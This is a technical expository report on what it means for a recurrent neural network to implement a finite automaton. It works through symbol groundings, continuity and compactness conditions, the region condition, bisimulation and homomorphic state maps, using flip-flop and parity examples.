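# Finite automata in recurrent neural networks: what it means for a network to implement a discrete system

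## Automata and recurrent networks as machines with a state

A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. A fixed table gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming symbol. A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, but its state is a list of real numbers. It computes each new list from the old one and the incoming item by multiplying by weights, adding, and squashing the results into a limited range. The weights usually come from training on examples. Engineers have used recurrent networks to recognize speech, predict time series and process written language, among other tasks.

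A finite automaton and a small recurrent network can both store one bit, or tell whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. The automaton needs only two states for either task. A network that does one of these tasks may work as the automaton works, or it may merely give the same answers on the strings that somebody has tried. An automaton's table determines its behaviour on strings of every length, while tests of a network cover only finitely many strings, so someone who knows that the network implements the automaton knows much more than someone with a list of passed tests. What "implements" should mean here is less obvious than it looks, and a definition should start from what the two machines have in common.

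### Finite automata

An *alphabet* is a finite set of symbols, called *letters*. A *string* is a finite, possibly empty sequence of letters, and a *language* is any set of strings. A *finite automaton* consists of an input alphabet Σ, a finite set Q of states, a transition function δ that maps a state and a letter to the next state, an initial state q₀, an output alphabet Γ and an output function θ. A Mealy machine emits an output letter on each transition, so θ depends on the current state and the incoming letter, while in a Moore machine θ depends only on the state just reached. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, notes that Mealy and Moore machines perform exactly the same translations of input strings into output strings.

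The simplest outputs are "yes" and "no". Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, dropped the output function and marked some states as final. Their automaton accepts a string if it is in a final state after reading the last letter. A language is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

Many languages are not regular. Rabin and Scott give the example of strings made of a block of zeros, a single one, and a second block of zeros of the same length as the first. An automaton with finitely many states must reach the same state after n zeros as after m zeros, for some two different lengths n and m. Whatever follows, it then accepts both strings or rejects both. So if it accepts n zeros, a one and n zeros, it also accepts m zeros, a one and n zeros, which is not in the language.

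A *semiautomaton* is an automaton without its initial state and outputs, leaving the triple of Σ, Q and δ. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) gives the following transition table for the *flip-flop*, the standard one-bit memory of digital circuits.

| Current state | after *set* | after *reset* | after *read* |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | high |
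| low | high | low | low |

We can make it an automaton by starting it in low and having it output 1 if the new state is high and 0 if it is low.

The *parity automaton* reads zeros and ones. Forcada writes it as a Mealy machine that outputs E for even and O for odd. Each cell below gives the next state followed by the output.

| Current state | after 0 | after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even, E | odd, O |
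| odd | odd, O | even, E |

The machine starts in the even state and turns the input 11100101 into OEOOOEEO. Several automata can share the same transition table. Forcada also gives a yes/no version that accepts strings with an even number of ones, while the course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) define the language PARITY as the strings with an odd number. The two acceptors give opposite answers for every string but share one semiautomaton.

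Both running examples have two states, but their letters act on them differently. In the flip-flop, *set* sends both states to high and *reset* sends both to low, so either command erases the effect of everything before it. *Read* leaves each state unchanged. The flip-flop's state therefore depends only on the latest command other than *read*. In the parity automaton, the letter 0 leaves each state unchanged and the letter 1 swaps them, so no letter erases the effect of earlier ones. The automaton's state depends on every 1 since the start of the string, and one miscounted letter makes every later answer wrong.

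### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network carries a vector of d real numbers, its *hidden state*. At each time step t it takes in an input vector uₜ, computes a new hidden state hₜ from the old one, and produces an output yₜ through a readout r:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, uₜ),  yₜ = r(hₜ).

In the simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, with the hyperbolic tangent as its activation function, the update is

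hₜ = tanh(V hₜ₋₁ + W uₜ + b).

Here V is a d-by-d matrix of recurrent weights, W is a matrix of input weights and b is a vector of biases. The function tanh maps each coordinate separately to a value between −1 and 1. The readout is often another weighted sum. Letters usually enter the network as *one-hot* vectors, each with a 1 in the position reserved for its letter and zeros everywhere else.

The smallest recurrent network has one unit, so its hidden state is a single number. With a recurrent weight of 2, an input weight of 1 and a bias of 0, the update is hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + uₜ). From a hidden state of 0.9, an input of 0 gives tanh(1.8), about 0.947, and a second input of 0 gives about 0.956. An input of −3 at 0.9 instead gives tanh(−1.2), about −0.834, and by symmetry an input of 3 at −0.9 gives about 0.834. If the output is 1 when the hidden state is positive and 0 otherwise, the unit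 behaves very much like a flip-flop, with inputs of 3, −3 and 0 corresponding to *set*, *reset* and *read*.

### One form for both machines

Knorozova and Ronca describe both automata and networks by a tuple ⟨U, X, f, x₀, Y, g⟩. (They write h for the output rule, but this report uses g to avoid confusion with the hidden state.) At each step, the machine in state xₜ₋₁ receives the input uₜ, moves to xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ) and outputs yₜ = g(xₜ₋₁, uₜ).

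| Part | Symbol | Finite automaton | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | U | the letters of Σ | a set of real vectors |
| states | X | the finite set Q | a set of real vectors |
| update rule | f | the table δ | for example tanh(Vh + Wu + b) |
| initial state | x₀ | q₀ | a starting vector h₀ |
| outputs | Y | the letters of Γ | a set of real vectors |
| output rule | g | the table θ | the readout |

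A readout that uses only the new hidden state also fits this form, because the new hidden state is a function of the old one and the input. The first three parts, ⟨U, X, f⟩, make up the *dynamics* of the machine, and the dynamics of an automaton are its semiautomaton. Knorozova and Ronca also require that the sets of inputs, states and outputs have a notion of distance, and that f and g be continuous. An automaton always meets the continuity requirement, because every function between finite sets of separate points is continuous. A network can fail it, but most of the usual activation functions satisfy it.

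### Equivalent states and the minimal automaton

A machine can have more states than its behaviour needs. For example, an automaton that counts ones modulo four has the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, starts in 0, and outputs E if the new count is even and O if it is odd.

| Current state | after 0 | after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, E | 1, O |
| 1 | 1, O | 2, E |
| 2 | 2, E | 3, O |
| 3 | 3, O | 0, E |

It gives the same outputs as the parity automaton on every string, but it has more states than it needs because some pairs of states are *equivalent*. Two states are equivalent if, for every possible future input string, the machine gives the same outputs starting from either one.

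States 0 and 2 pass this test. Both output E on the letter 0 and O on the letter 1. They stay where they are after a 0 and move to states 1 and 3 after a 1. States 1 and 3 both output O on a 0 and E on a 1, and they either stay where they are or move back to the pair 0 and 2. The two runs therefore always remain in one of these pairs, and their outputs never differ, however long the string is. States 0 and 1 fail the test after one letter, because state 0 outputs E on the letter 0 and state 1 outputs O.

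Merging {0, 2} into one state and {1, 3} into another gives back the parity table. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) describes the general procedure. Each group of equivalent states becomes one state of a new machine, and on each letter a group moves to the group that contains its members' successors. These successors always belong to the same group. If some string could tell apart the successors of two equivalent states, then the letter followed by that string would tell apart the two original states, contradicting their equivalence.

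An automaton is the *minimal automaton* for its behaviour if no two of its states are equivalent and every state can be reached from the initial state by some string. Knorozova and Ronca call it canonical. It is unique up to the names of its states. One can also construct it from a language alone, by putting two strings in the same group if every continuation puts both of them in the language or neither. Rabin and Scott, who credit the result to Anil Nerode, show that the number of groups is the smallest number of states that any automaton for the language can have. Parity has two groups, the strings with an even number of ones and those with an odd number.

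The definition does not require a finite set of states. Tiňo and colleagues apply it to networks whose states fill an open cube of real vectors. Suppose the one-unit network above receives only the inputs 3, −3 and 0. From any hidden state between −1 and 1, an input of 3 makes the next state positive, −3 makes it negative, and 0 preserves the sign. Any two positive states therefore give the same outputs for the same future inputs, and so do any two non-positive states. The uncountable set of states forms two groups, with the same transition table as the flip-flop.

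The outputs of the four-state counter do not show whether it has two states or four, so even machines that behave identically may follow different transition tables.

### A common origin in nerve nets

Automata theory and neural network theory have the same starting point. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) proposed a greatly simplified model of a neuron, which fires at a given time step only if enough excitatory signals and no inhibitory ones reached it one step before. They paid special attention to nets with "circles", closed paths around which activity can travel indefinitely. A neuron's firing in such a net may reflect an event at some unspecified time in the past, which is a rudimentary form of memory.

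The logician Stephen Kleene (1951) studied which events a net of McCulloch–Pitts neurons can represent in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a RAND Corporation memorandum that became a paper in 1956. He found the 1943 treatment of arbitrary nets obscure and started afresh. He defined a finite automaton as a finite collection of cells, each with finitely many possible conditions. A nerve net is the special case in which every cell has two conditions, so a net with m inner neurons has 2ᵐ internal states. Kleene proved that the events an automaton can represent are exactly those he called regular, which is where the term "regular language" comes from. In a 1967 book, Marvin Minsky showed that for every finite automaton, some net of McCulloch–Pitts neurons behaves identically.

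The question of implementation hardly arises for these early nets, since a net of on-off neurons is a finite automaton. Kleene acknowledged that this was an idealisation. He assumed that neurons never misfire, and he remarked that many control processes in the body are partly analog. Later researchers gave up the on-off neuron for a practical reason, which Forcada and Carrasco (2001) explain in *Finite-state computation in analog neural networks*. The usual training method changes the weights by small amounts in whatever direction reduces the error, but in a network of on-off units the error does not vary continuously with the weights. Smooth functions such as tanh solve this problem, but they also make the state a point in a continuum.

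A finite automaton reads letters and has finitely many states, whereas a tanh network reads vectors and has uncountably many possible states. Forcada and Carrasco observe that nothing in the network's design biases it towards finite-state behaviour. Some recurrent networks can recognise languages that no finite automaton can. In an exercise from the course notes, students build one that recognises the non-regular language of strings with more ones than zeros, using whole-number weights and an activation function with no upper limit.

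Even the single unit that behaves as a flip-flop does so only under a chosen description. A flip-flop does not change under the *read* command, but the unit's hidden state went from 0.9 to 0.947 to 0.956. The two runs match only if all positive numbers count as "high". The inputs need a similar convention, which causes more difficulty. If the unit receives −0.5, which is neither 3 nor −3 nor 0, a hidden state of 0.9 moves to about 0.86 and the output stays at 1, but a hidden state of 0.1 moves to about −0.29 and the output drops to 0. Two states that had been equivalent now produce different outputs, and the network's equations do not determine whether −0.5 is a weak *reset*, a noisy *read* or no letter at all.

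## Symbol groundings: how vectors come to stand for letters

The unit with the update hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + uₜ) behaves like a flip-flop if the inputs 3, −3 and 0 stand for *set*, *reset* and *read*. Knorozova and Ronca formalize this kind of assignment as a *symbol grounding*. Given a set Z of real vectors and an alphabet Λ, a symbol grounding from Z to Λ is a continuous, surjective function λ that assigns a letter to each vector in Z. Surjectivity means that every letter has at least one vector. It is a less consequential requirement than continuity, because one can delete any letter that no vector stands for.

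A network needs an *input grounding* λ_Σ, from its set U of input vectors to the input alphabet Σ, and an *output grounding* λ_Γ, from its set Y of output vectors to the output alphabet Γ. Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, use the pair to define what it means for a network N to implement a function F from strings over Σ to letters of Γ. Write N(u₁…uₜ) for the network's last output after it has read the vectors u₁ to uₜ. Then N *implements* F if

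λ_Γ(N(u₁…uₜ)) = F(λ_Σ(u₁)…λ_Σ(uₜ))

for every sequence of vectors in U, of every length. On the left, the network runs on vectors and somebody reads a letter off the result. On the right, somebody translates the vectors into letters first and then applies F. If the letters are themselves vectors, such as one-hot vectors, both groundings can be the identity, and the equation reduces to the plain statement that N and F agree.

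The word "grounding" also has an older use. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people give them, and compares the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Knorozova and Ronca use "grounding" for a function that an analyst writes down, and a network can satisfy the equation whether or not anything in it has meaning in Harnad's sense.

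### Parity over a noisy wire

Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 0 volts and 1 as 5 volts, and the wire adds an error of up to 1 volt in either direction. The input set U is then [−1, 1] ∪ [4, 6], and λ_Σ maps the lower interval to 0 and the upper one to 1. Let outputs in [½, 1] stand for an even number of ones so far and outputs in [−1, −½] for an odd number. The voltages 4.7, −0.3, 5.2 and 4.1 stand for the string 1011, which has three ones, so the network's fourth output must lie in the odd interval. The same is true for 4.0, 0.9, 6.0 and 5.5, and for each of the uncountably many other voltage sequences that stand for 1011.

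A network can compute parity at every length when the input voltages are exact and still fail when they are slightly off. For example, suppose a unit adds up its inputs by hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + uₜ/5, starting from 0, and outputs cos(πhₜ). If every voltage is exactly 0 or 5, the state equals the number of ones so far, and the output is 1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. The unit therefore implements parity with U = {0, 5}. But if four zeros arrive at 1 volt each, the state is 0.8 and the output is about −0.81, which stands for "odd", although 0000 contains no ones. Smaller errors only delay the failure. If every zero arrives at 0.01 volts, the output enters the interval for "odd" after 334 zeros.

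The repair is to clean up each voltage before adding it. Let β(u) be 0 up to 1 volt, rise in a straight line to 1 at 4 volts, and stay at 1 from there on:

β(u) = (max(0, u − 1) − max(0, u − 4)) / 3.

A feedforward network (one without recurrent connections) can compute β with two units. The new unit hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + β(uₜ) counts the ones without error, at least in exact arithmetic, and implements parity on all of U. The ramp needs the three-volt gap between the intervals because a continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1. The equation constrains only the outputs, so hₜ is allowed to grow without limit even though the parity automaton has two states.

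The equation also determines which letter an input of −0.5 to the tanh unit can stand for. If the unit starts at −0.9 and U contains 3, −3, 0 and −0.5, the unit implements the flip-flop when −0.5 stands for *read*. An input of 3 takes the state to at least tanh(1), about 0.76, and neither 0 nor −0.5 can then bring it below that value, so the output remains 1 until the next −3. If the state is negative, both inputs leave it negative. If −0.5 stands for *reset*, the equation fails because the output is still 1 after an input of 3 followed by −0.5.

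An input of −1 has no correct grounding. After a 3, three inputs of −1 in a row take the state to 0.583, 0.165 and −0.585, so the outputs are 1, 1 and 0. These outputs don't fit *reset*, which would give a 0 immediately, or *set* or *read*, which would both give a 1 throughout. The unit is therefore a flip-flop only if U excludes −1.

### Continuity, gaps and compact sets

When the alphabet is finite, continuity means that around each vector in Z there is some distance within which all other vectors in Z have the same letter. The letter therefore cannot change along an unbroken path in Z, because some point on the path would then have vectors with a different letter arbitrarily close to it. A grounding is thus constant on every connected piece of Z, so Z must have at least as many separate pieces as there are letters. The full range from −1 to 6 volts is a single piece, so it has no grounding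 onto {0, 1}. The usual rule that anything below 2.5 volts is a 0 and anything else is a 1 is not a grounding on that range because it is discontinuous at 2.5 volts.

Deleting the single point 2.5 makes the rule continuous but barely separates the letters. On the remaining set, [−1, 2.5) ∪ (2.5, 6], the voltages 2.499 and 2.501 stand for different letters, and other such pairs are even closer together. No feedforward network with continuous activation functions can match the rule on this set to within any error smaller than ½. The network's function is continuous at 2.5, so its values just below and just above that point are nearly equal, whereas the rule gives 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

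Compactness rules this case out. A set of real vectors is *compact* if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. When Z is compact, the vectors that stand for any one letter also form a compact set. Two disjoint compact sets always have a closest pair of points, one in each, and the distance between those points is positive. With finitely many letters, the smallest of these distances is a gap that separates every pair of letters. On the noisy wire, the closest pair is 1 volt and 4 volts, so the gap is 3 volts.

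Both halves of the definition matter. The set with 2.5 deleted is bounded but does not contain its limit point 2.5. The numbers 2, 3, 4, … together with 2 + ½, 3 + ⅓, 4 + ¼, … contain all their limit points but are unbounded. If the whole numbers stand for one letter and the rest for another, the distance from each whole number to the nearest number for the other letter shrinks towards zero as the numbers grow.

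Knorozova and Ronca assume that U is compact because they rely on Kurt Hornik's 1991 theorem that feedforward networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as one likes. Each neuron in their networks accepts an interval of input values for each command, such as *set* or *reset*. The ideal input stage translates a vector into its letter, the letter into a command, and the command into the midpoint of that command's interval. This function is continuous on U because the grounding is continuous. A feedforward network that approximates it to within half the width of the narrowest interval always outputs a value in the interval for the correct command.

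For the outputs they make a different assumption. A grounding is *robust* if every letter has at least one ball of non-zero radius in Z whose vectors all stand for that letter. On the real line, a ball is an interval. The ideal readout can aim at the centre of the right ball, and a feedforward readout whose error is smaller than the smallest radius still lands inside it. (The proof itself calls the output grounding "ε-robust", a term that the definition does not supply. Taking ε below the smallest radius gives it the sense that the argument needs.)

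One ball per letter is enough for this purpose because the person who builds the network chooses where its outputs go. It gives much weaker protection to a network that has already been trained, because robustness in this sense guarantees only that safe output values exist, not that the network uses them. Suppose Y is the real line without zero, with positive numbers standing for 1 and negative numbers for 0. This grounding is robust, with balls of radius ½ around 1 and −1, but there is no gap between the regions for the two letters. A trained network might output 0.001 after one string and −0.001 after another and still satisfy the equation, but an error of 0.002 in the readout could then change a letter.

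The input grounding need not be robust. The set {0, 5} contains no interval, but it is compact and has a gap of 5 volts, so the adding unit could pass with U = {0, 5}.

### Fixed vectors, regions and encoders

Forcada connects vectors and letters differently in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of the book on neural networks (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network). Each input letter has its own fixed vector, though Forcada notes that one could use a region instead. Each output letter has a non-empty region of Y. These regions must not overlap, but they need not cover all of Y. Knorozova and Ronca would get the same effect by removing the uncovered parts from Y. Forcada does not require continuity, however, so the regions y < 0 and y ≥ 0 are acceptable even though they touch.

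If each letter of a finite alphabet is represented by one fixed input vector, the network visits only countably many states, since each finite string leads to one state and there are countably many such strings. If any voltage within an interval can represent a letter, the network may visit uncountably many states.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, go in the opposite direction and use an *encoder* to map each letter to an input. The language the network recognises then depends only on how the encoded letters change its state. They also show that enlarging the set of admissible inputs can add to the network's available state changes but never remove any.

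Any grounding yields encoders, since we can pick one vector for each letter. A network that implements F under the grounding also computes F under every such encoder. The converse is false. The adding unit stays correct forever when the encoder sends 0 to 0 volts and 1 to 5 volts, but it makes errors if we widen these two points to intervals, however narrow.

The conventions therefore support different claims about inputs that never occurred in training.

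| Convention | What stands for a letter | What a proof for all strings covers |
|---|---|---|
| encoder (Nowak and colleagues) | one vector | new and longer strings, made of the same vectors |
| fixed vector or region (Forcada) | one vector, or optionally a region | the same, or every sequence of vectors from the regions |
| grounding (Knorozova and Ronca) | every vector in one or more pieces of U | every sequence of vectors from U, including vectors absent from training |

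An encoder covers every input to a network that reads text and stores one vector per letter, because the network receives only those vectors. It covers almost none of the inputs to a network that reads voltages from a noisy wire, because the voltage is almost never exactly 5. None of the conventions supports a claim about vectors outside the chosen set, so the proof for U doesn't cover what happens if 2.5 volts arrives on the noisy wire.

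### How much work a grounding can do

An input grounding maps one vector at a time to a letter. A voltage of 4.7 stands for a 1 whether it arrives first or hundredth, so the grounding cannot count the 1s, and the memory has to come from elsewhere. But the definition does not limit how hard it can be to determine the letter for a single vector.

*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) describes an application in which the inputs are sequences of images, each showing one character, and the task is to decide whether the resulting string belongs to a regular language. It treats the task as an exact grounding from images to letters followed by an automaton. The automaton is known in advance, and a neural classifier learns to approximate the grounding. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), by the same three authors, makes the same division in a grid world. Each image there shows which item,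 if any, the agent is standing on, and the machine's state tracks which items the agent has already visited. Saying that such a system implements a small automaton fairly describes its memory but leaves out the image recognition, which may be much harder.

Continuity is also a problem for images. Any image can fade gradually into any other, so the set of all images of a given size is connected and has no grounding onto two or more letters. An exact grounding needs a restricted set, such as clear pictures of a 0 or a 1 with nothing in between. Trained classifiers usually get around this by returning a probability for each letter. Umili and colleagues carry this uncertainty forward by computing the next state under every possible letter and averaging the results, weighted by the letters' probabilities.

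For parity, this makes uncertainty build up. Suppose the classifier gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 every time. After t images, the probability of the correct state is ½(1 + 0.8ᵗ), which is 0.90 after one image, 0.66 after five and 0.51 after twenty. Choosing the most probable letter for each image would restore the exact parity, but the choice changes discontinuously where two letters are equally probable. A flip-flop is much less affected, because one confidently recognised *set* or *reset* removes all earlier uncertainty about its state.

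If the training data contain only final answers, the classifier can also learn the wrong letters. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews such errors, known as *reasoning shortcuts*. In its main example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and a model that confuses the two still stops whenever it should. The same kind of error can occur with parity if all the training strings have even length. In such strings, the number of zeros and the number of ones are either both even or both odd, so a classifier can take every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 and still give the right final answer, but it will be wrong on every string of odd length.

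Strings of odd length would reveal that mistake, but for some automata more data wouldn't help. One task in the grid world is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. If the reward depends only on whether the agent has finished, swapping the labels "pickaxe" and "door" doesn't change the output on any sequence. Umili and colleagues (2024) call a shortcut *unremovable* when it depends only on the structure of the task. The system then satisfies the equation under two different groundings, and its outputs give no reason to prefer either.

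An output grounding can do more of the computation than an input grounding can, because a single output vector may encode the whole input. Consider the unit hₜ = ¼hₜ₋₁ + ½uₜ + ¼, which starts at 0, reads bits and outputs its state. Written in base 4, the state lists all the bits so far, latest first, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. Different strings give different numbers, and each number lies at a positive distance from all the others. If Y contains just these numbers, every way of assigning letters to them is continuous. So for every language, including parity and nonregular languages, there is a grounding under which this unit implements it. Adding small intervals around the numbers would make these groundings robust as well.

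Requiring Y to be compact would rule this out. Any grounding would then have a positive gap, while two strings that share their last k bits give numbers less than 4⁻ᵏ apart. For large enough k, the two strings would have to receive the same letter, so the letter could not always give the parity, which depends on every bit. Knorozova and Ronca do not require Y to be compact, but they fix both groundings before choosing the network, which at least prevents fitting a grounding to an existing network.

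Nowak and colleagues end their networks with an "accepting core", an output module that can have several states and therefore its own memory. They point out that this module may recognise regular languages that the network beneath it cannot. With two states, it could compute parity from a network that merely passes the input bits along, so anyone who says a system implements an automaton has to count the states of this module too.

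## What counts as the same machine

The parity automaton and the four-state counter give the same output on every string, although their transitions differ. Saying that a network "is" a parity automaton can therefore mean several things. The table lists four of these meanings from weakest to strongest, and each implies those above it.

| Relation between a network and an automaton | What has to match | What it leaves open |
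|---|---|---|
| agreement on a sample | the outputs on a finite list of strings | all other strings |
| equal outputs | the outputs on all strings | the transition table behind them |
| region condition | the outputs, and the transitions between regions of hidden states | whether the regions touch |
| homomorphic representation with matching start and outputs | the same, through a continuous state map | how far apart the regions are |

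In the examples below, each output depends only on the state just reached. A network's "output" often means the letter its output vector stands for.

### Equal outputs, on a sample and on every string

Suppose a unit counts the ones in its input but stops at ten. Its state starts at 0 and updates by hₜ = min(hₜ₋₁ + uₜ, 10), and its output is cos(πhₜ), where 1 means the number of ones is even and −1 means it is odd. The output is correct for every string with at most ten ones, which includes all 2,047 strings of up to ten bits. Once the state reaches 10, it stays there, and the output stays "even" whatever the later input. The unit is therefore wrong on exactly a quarter of twenty-bit strings, those with an odd number of ones greater than ten.

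A finite test can show whether two machines give the same outputs on every string, if both have finitely many states and we know how many. For machines with m and n states, trying all strings of length up to m + n − 2 is enough. We can group the states of both machines so that two states are in the same group if they give the same outputs for all strings of length up to k. Raising k by one either splits some group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, no larger k will split a group. There are at least two groups at the start (unless all outputs are the same) and never more than m + n, so at most m + n − 2 splits can occur. The capped unit has eleven reachable states and the parity automaton has two, so the bound is eleven, and the shortest string on which they differ is eleven ones.

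There is no such bound for a network with an unknown number of reachable states, since the cap could be a million. The problem also arises in practice. According to Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada, in *Efficient encodings of finite automata in discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, trained networks usually behave like the target machine only up to a certain string length, a failure researchers call instability.

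We can prove that two machines agree on infinitely many strings without trying them all. The standard tool is a *bisimulation*, which Rutten (1998), in *Automata and Coinduction (an exercise in coalgebra)*, defines as a relation between the states of two machines in which related states give the same output and, for each input letter, have related successors. If a bisimulation relates the two initial states, the machines give equal outputs after each letter of any string. Conversely, if two machines give equal outputs on all strings, some bisimulation relates their initial states, because "gives the same outputs on all future strings" is itself a bisimulation. Rutten allows infinite sets of states, so this is also true of networks.

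For finite machines, we can build the relation by starting with the pair of initial states and adding successors until no new pairs appear. With the four-state counter and the parity automaton, this gives (0, even), (1, odd), (2, even) and (3, odd), and then returns to (0, even). The outputs match in all four pairs, so the two machines agree on every string. With the capped unit, the pairs run from (0, even) to (10, even), and the next 1 produces (10, odd), where the outputs differ. If a network has infinitely many reachable hidden states, this procedure may never stop, and we have to define the whole relation at once.

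### The region condition

Forcada's condition in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* is a way to supply it. A network behaves as a given automaton if we can choose regions and vectors that meet six requirements:

1. *States.* Each automaton state q has a nonempty region X(q) of hidden states. The regions do not overlap, but they need not cover all hidden states.
2. *Input letters.* Each input letter σ has a vector u(σ) or a region, as before.
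3. *Output letters.* Each output letter γ has its own non-overlapping region Y(γ), also as before.
4. *Start.* The network's initial state lies in the region of the automaton's initial state.
5. *Transitions.* If the automaton moves from q to q′ on the letter σ, the network's update with the input u(σ) carries every hidden state in X(q) into X(q′).
6. *Outputs.* If the automaton outputs γ in state q, the readout sends every hidden state in X(q) into Y(γ). For a Mealy machine, the same must hold for each pair of a state and an input letter.

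The unit hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + uₜ) meets the transition requirement for the flip-flop with the region [½, 1] for high and [−1, −½] for low. Two states and three letters give six inclusions to check. Because tanh is increasing, we only need to check the endpoints of each interval. *Read*, with input 0, maps [½, 1] to the interval from tanh(1) to tanh(2), about 0.76 to 0.96, which lies inside [½, 1]. *Set*, with input 3, maps [−1, −½] to the same interval and [½, 1] to values even closer to 1. The other three inclusions follow by symmetry. If we start the unit at −0.9 and read positive outputs as 1 and the rest as 0, all six requirements hold.

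Those few inclusions cover strings of every length, since each step starts in a correct region and ends in one. In Rutten's terms, the relation "h lies in X(q)" is a bisimulation. It also relates each hidden state to at most one automaton state, because the regions do not overlap.

A network can give the same outputs as an automaton without meeting the region condition for it. For example, the unit hₜ = (1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁ starts at 1 and changes sign whenever it reads a 1. If positive states stand for "even" and negative ones for "odd", it gives the same outputs as the four-state counter. If it also had a region for each of the counter's states, reading two 1s would have to move a hidden state from the region for 0 to the region for 2. But two sign changes return every hidden state to its original value, so that state would lie in both regions, which must not overlap.

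### Homomorphic representation

Knorozova and Ronca compare dynamics instead of complete machines. Let X′ be a set of hidden states that the network never leaves: if h is in X′, so is f(h, u) for every input u in U. The network *homomorphically represents* a semiautomaton with states Q if, for some such X′, there is a continuous function ψ from X′ onto Q with

ψ(f(h, u)) = δ(ψ(h), λ(u))

for every h in X′ and every u in U. Here λ is the input grounding. (If the two machines read the same inputs, it drops out and the equation becomes ψ(f(x, u)) = δ(ψ(x), u).) On the left, the network takes a step and we look up the automaton state afterwards. On the right, we look up the automaton state first and then follow the transition table. The function ψ is a state map, and the equation makes it a *homomorphism*.

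"Homomorphism" has slightly different meanings elsewhere. Rutten's homomorphisms must also preserve outputs, and *Bisimulations for fuzzy automata* (2011) further requires them to send the initial state to the initial state. Neither work requires the map to be continuous or to reach every state of the target. Under Rutten's definition, a function f between state sets is a homomorphism if and only if the pairs (s, f(s)) form a bisimulation. A homomorphism is thus a bisimulation that pairs each state of the first machine with exactly one state of the second.

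Two systems can be related by a bisimulation even when there is no homomorphism between them. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) introduces bisimulations with an example of two systems, with two and three states, that have no homomorphism in either direction. Another example is a pair of counters that count ones modulo four and modulo six and output the parity. Relating all states with the same parity gives a bisimulation. Four ones return the four-state counter to the state it started in but move the six-state counter to a different state, so there is no homomorphism from the first to the second. There is none in the other direction either, because six ones return the six-state counter to its starting state but move the four-state counter by two. Both counters have a homomorphism onto the parity automaton, their common minimal automaton.

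If a state map also matches the initial states and the outputs, the region condition follows, with X(q) as the set of hidden states that ψ sends to q. Conversely, the regions define a map that satisfies the transition equation, but the map need not be continuous because regions may touch. For example, suppose a unit takes two input numbers, aₜ and bₜ, and has the update hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ. Its inputs are *set* (0, 1), which makes the state 1; *reset* (0, 0), which makes it 0; and *read* (½, 0), which halves it. If the unit starts at 0, and all positive numbers count as high and 0 as low, it meets Forcada's condition for the flip-flop, provided that the output regions may also touch.

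The same unit does not homomorphically represent the flip-flop. Any set of hidden states that the unit never leaves must contain 1 and 0, which *set* and *reset* produce, and therefore also ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The transition equation forces ψ to send 1 and all these fractions to high, and 0 to low. Since the fractions come arbitrarily close to 0, every such ψ is discontinuous there.

### From a state map to equal outputs

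Knorozova and Ronca prove that if a network's dynamics homomorphically represent those of an automaton, then some system with the network's dynamics has the same outputs as the automaton.

The proof constructs such a system. Since ψ reaches every automaton state, some hidden state h₀ has ψ(h₀) = q₀, and the network starts there. Its new readout gives the letter θ(ψ(h)), the output of the automaton state that h stands for. Now run both machines on the same inputs. If their states correspond before step t, so that ψ(hₜ₋₁) = qₜ₋₁, then

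ψ(hₜ) = ψ(f(hₜ₋₁, uₜ)) = δ(ψ(hₜ₋₁), λ(uₜ)) = δ(qₜ₋₁, λ(uₜ)) = qₜ.

They correspond at the start, so by induction they correspond at every step, and the outputs are always equal.

The new readout may differ from the network's own. If we replace the tanh unit's readout with a constant, the unit's dynamics still represent the flip-flop, but its output no longer depends on the stored bit. Only the new readout's values on X′ matter. A continuous function on X′ may have no continuous extension to the remaining hidden states, and the proposition as stated in Knorozova and Ronca's 2024 paper does not guarantee a continuous readout.

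### From equal outputs to a state map

The converse needs more assumptions. Suppose a network has a continuous update and its output letter is a continuous function of its hidden state. If the network gives the same outputs as a minimal automaton on all input sequences, then its dynamics homomorphically represent the automaton's.

To prove this, let X′ be the set of hidden states that the network can reach from its initial state. The network never leaves this set. For each h in X′, pick an input sequence w that leads to h, and let ψ(h) be the state that the automaton reaches after w. In other words, send each reachable hidden state to the automaton state with the same future outputs. This function has the required properties:

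- *It does not depend on the choice of w.* Suppose w and w′ both lead to h. Whatever inputs follow, the network gives the same outputs after w as after w′. So does the automaton, since its outputs equal the network's. The two automaton states are therefore equivalent, and in a minimal automaton equivalent states are identical.
- *It reaches every automaton state.* Some string leads to each state of a minimal automaton, and ψ sends the hidden state that the network reaches after the same string to that state.
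- *It satisfies the transition equation.* If w leads to h, then w followed by u leads to f(h, u). The automaton state after this longer sequence is δ(ψ(h), λ(u)).
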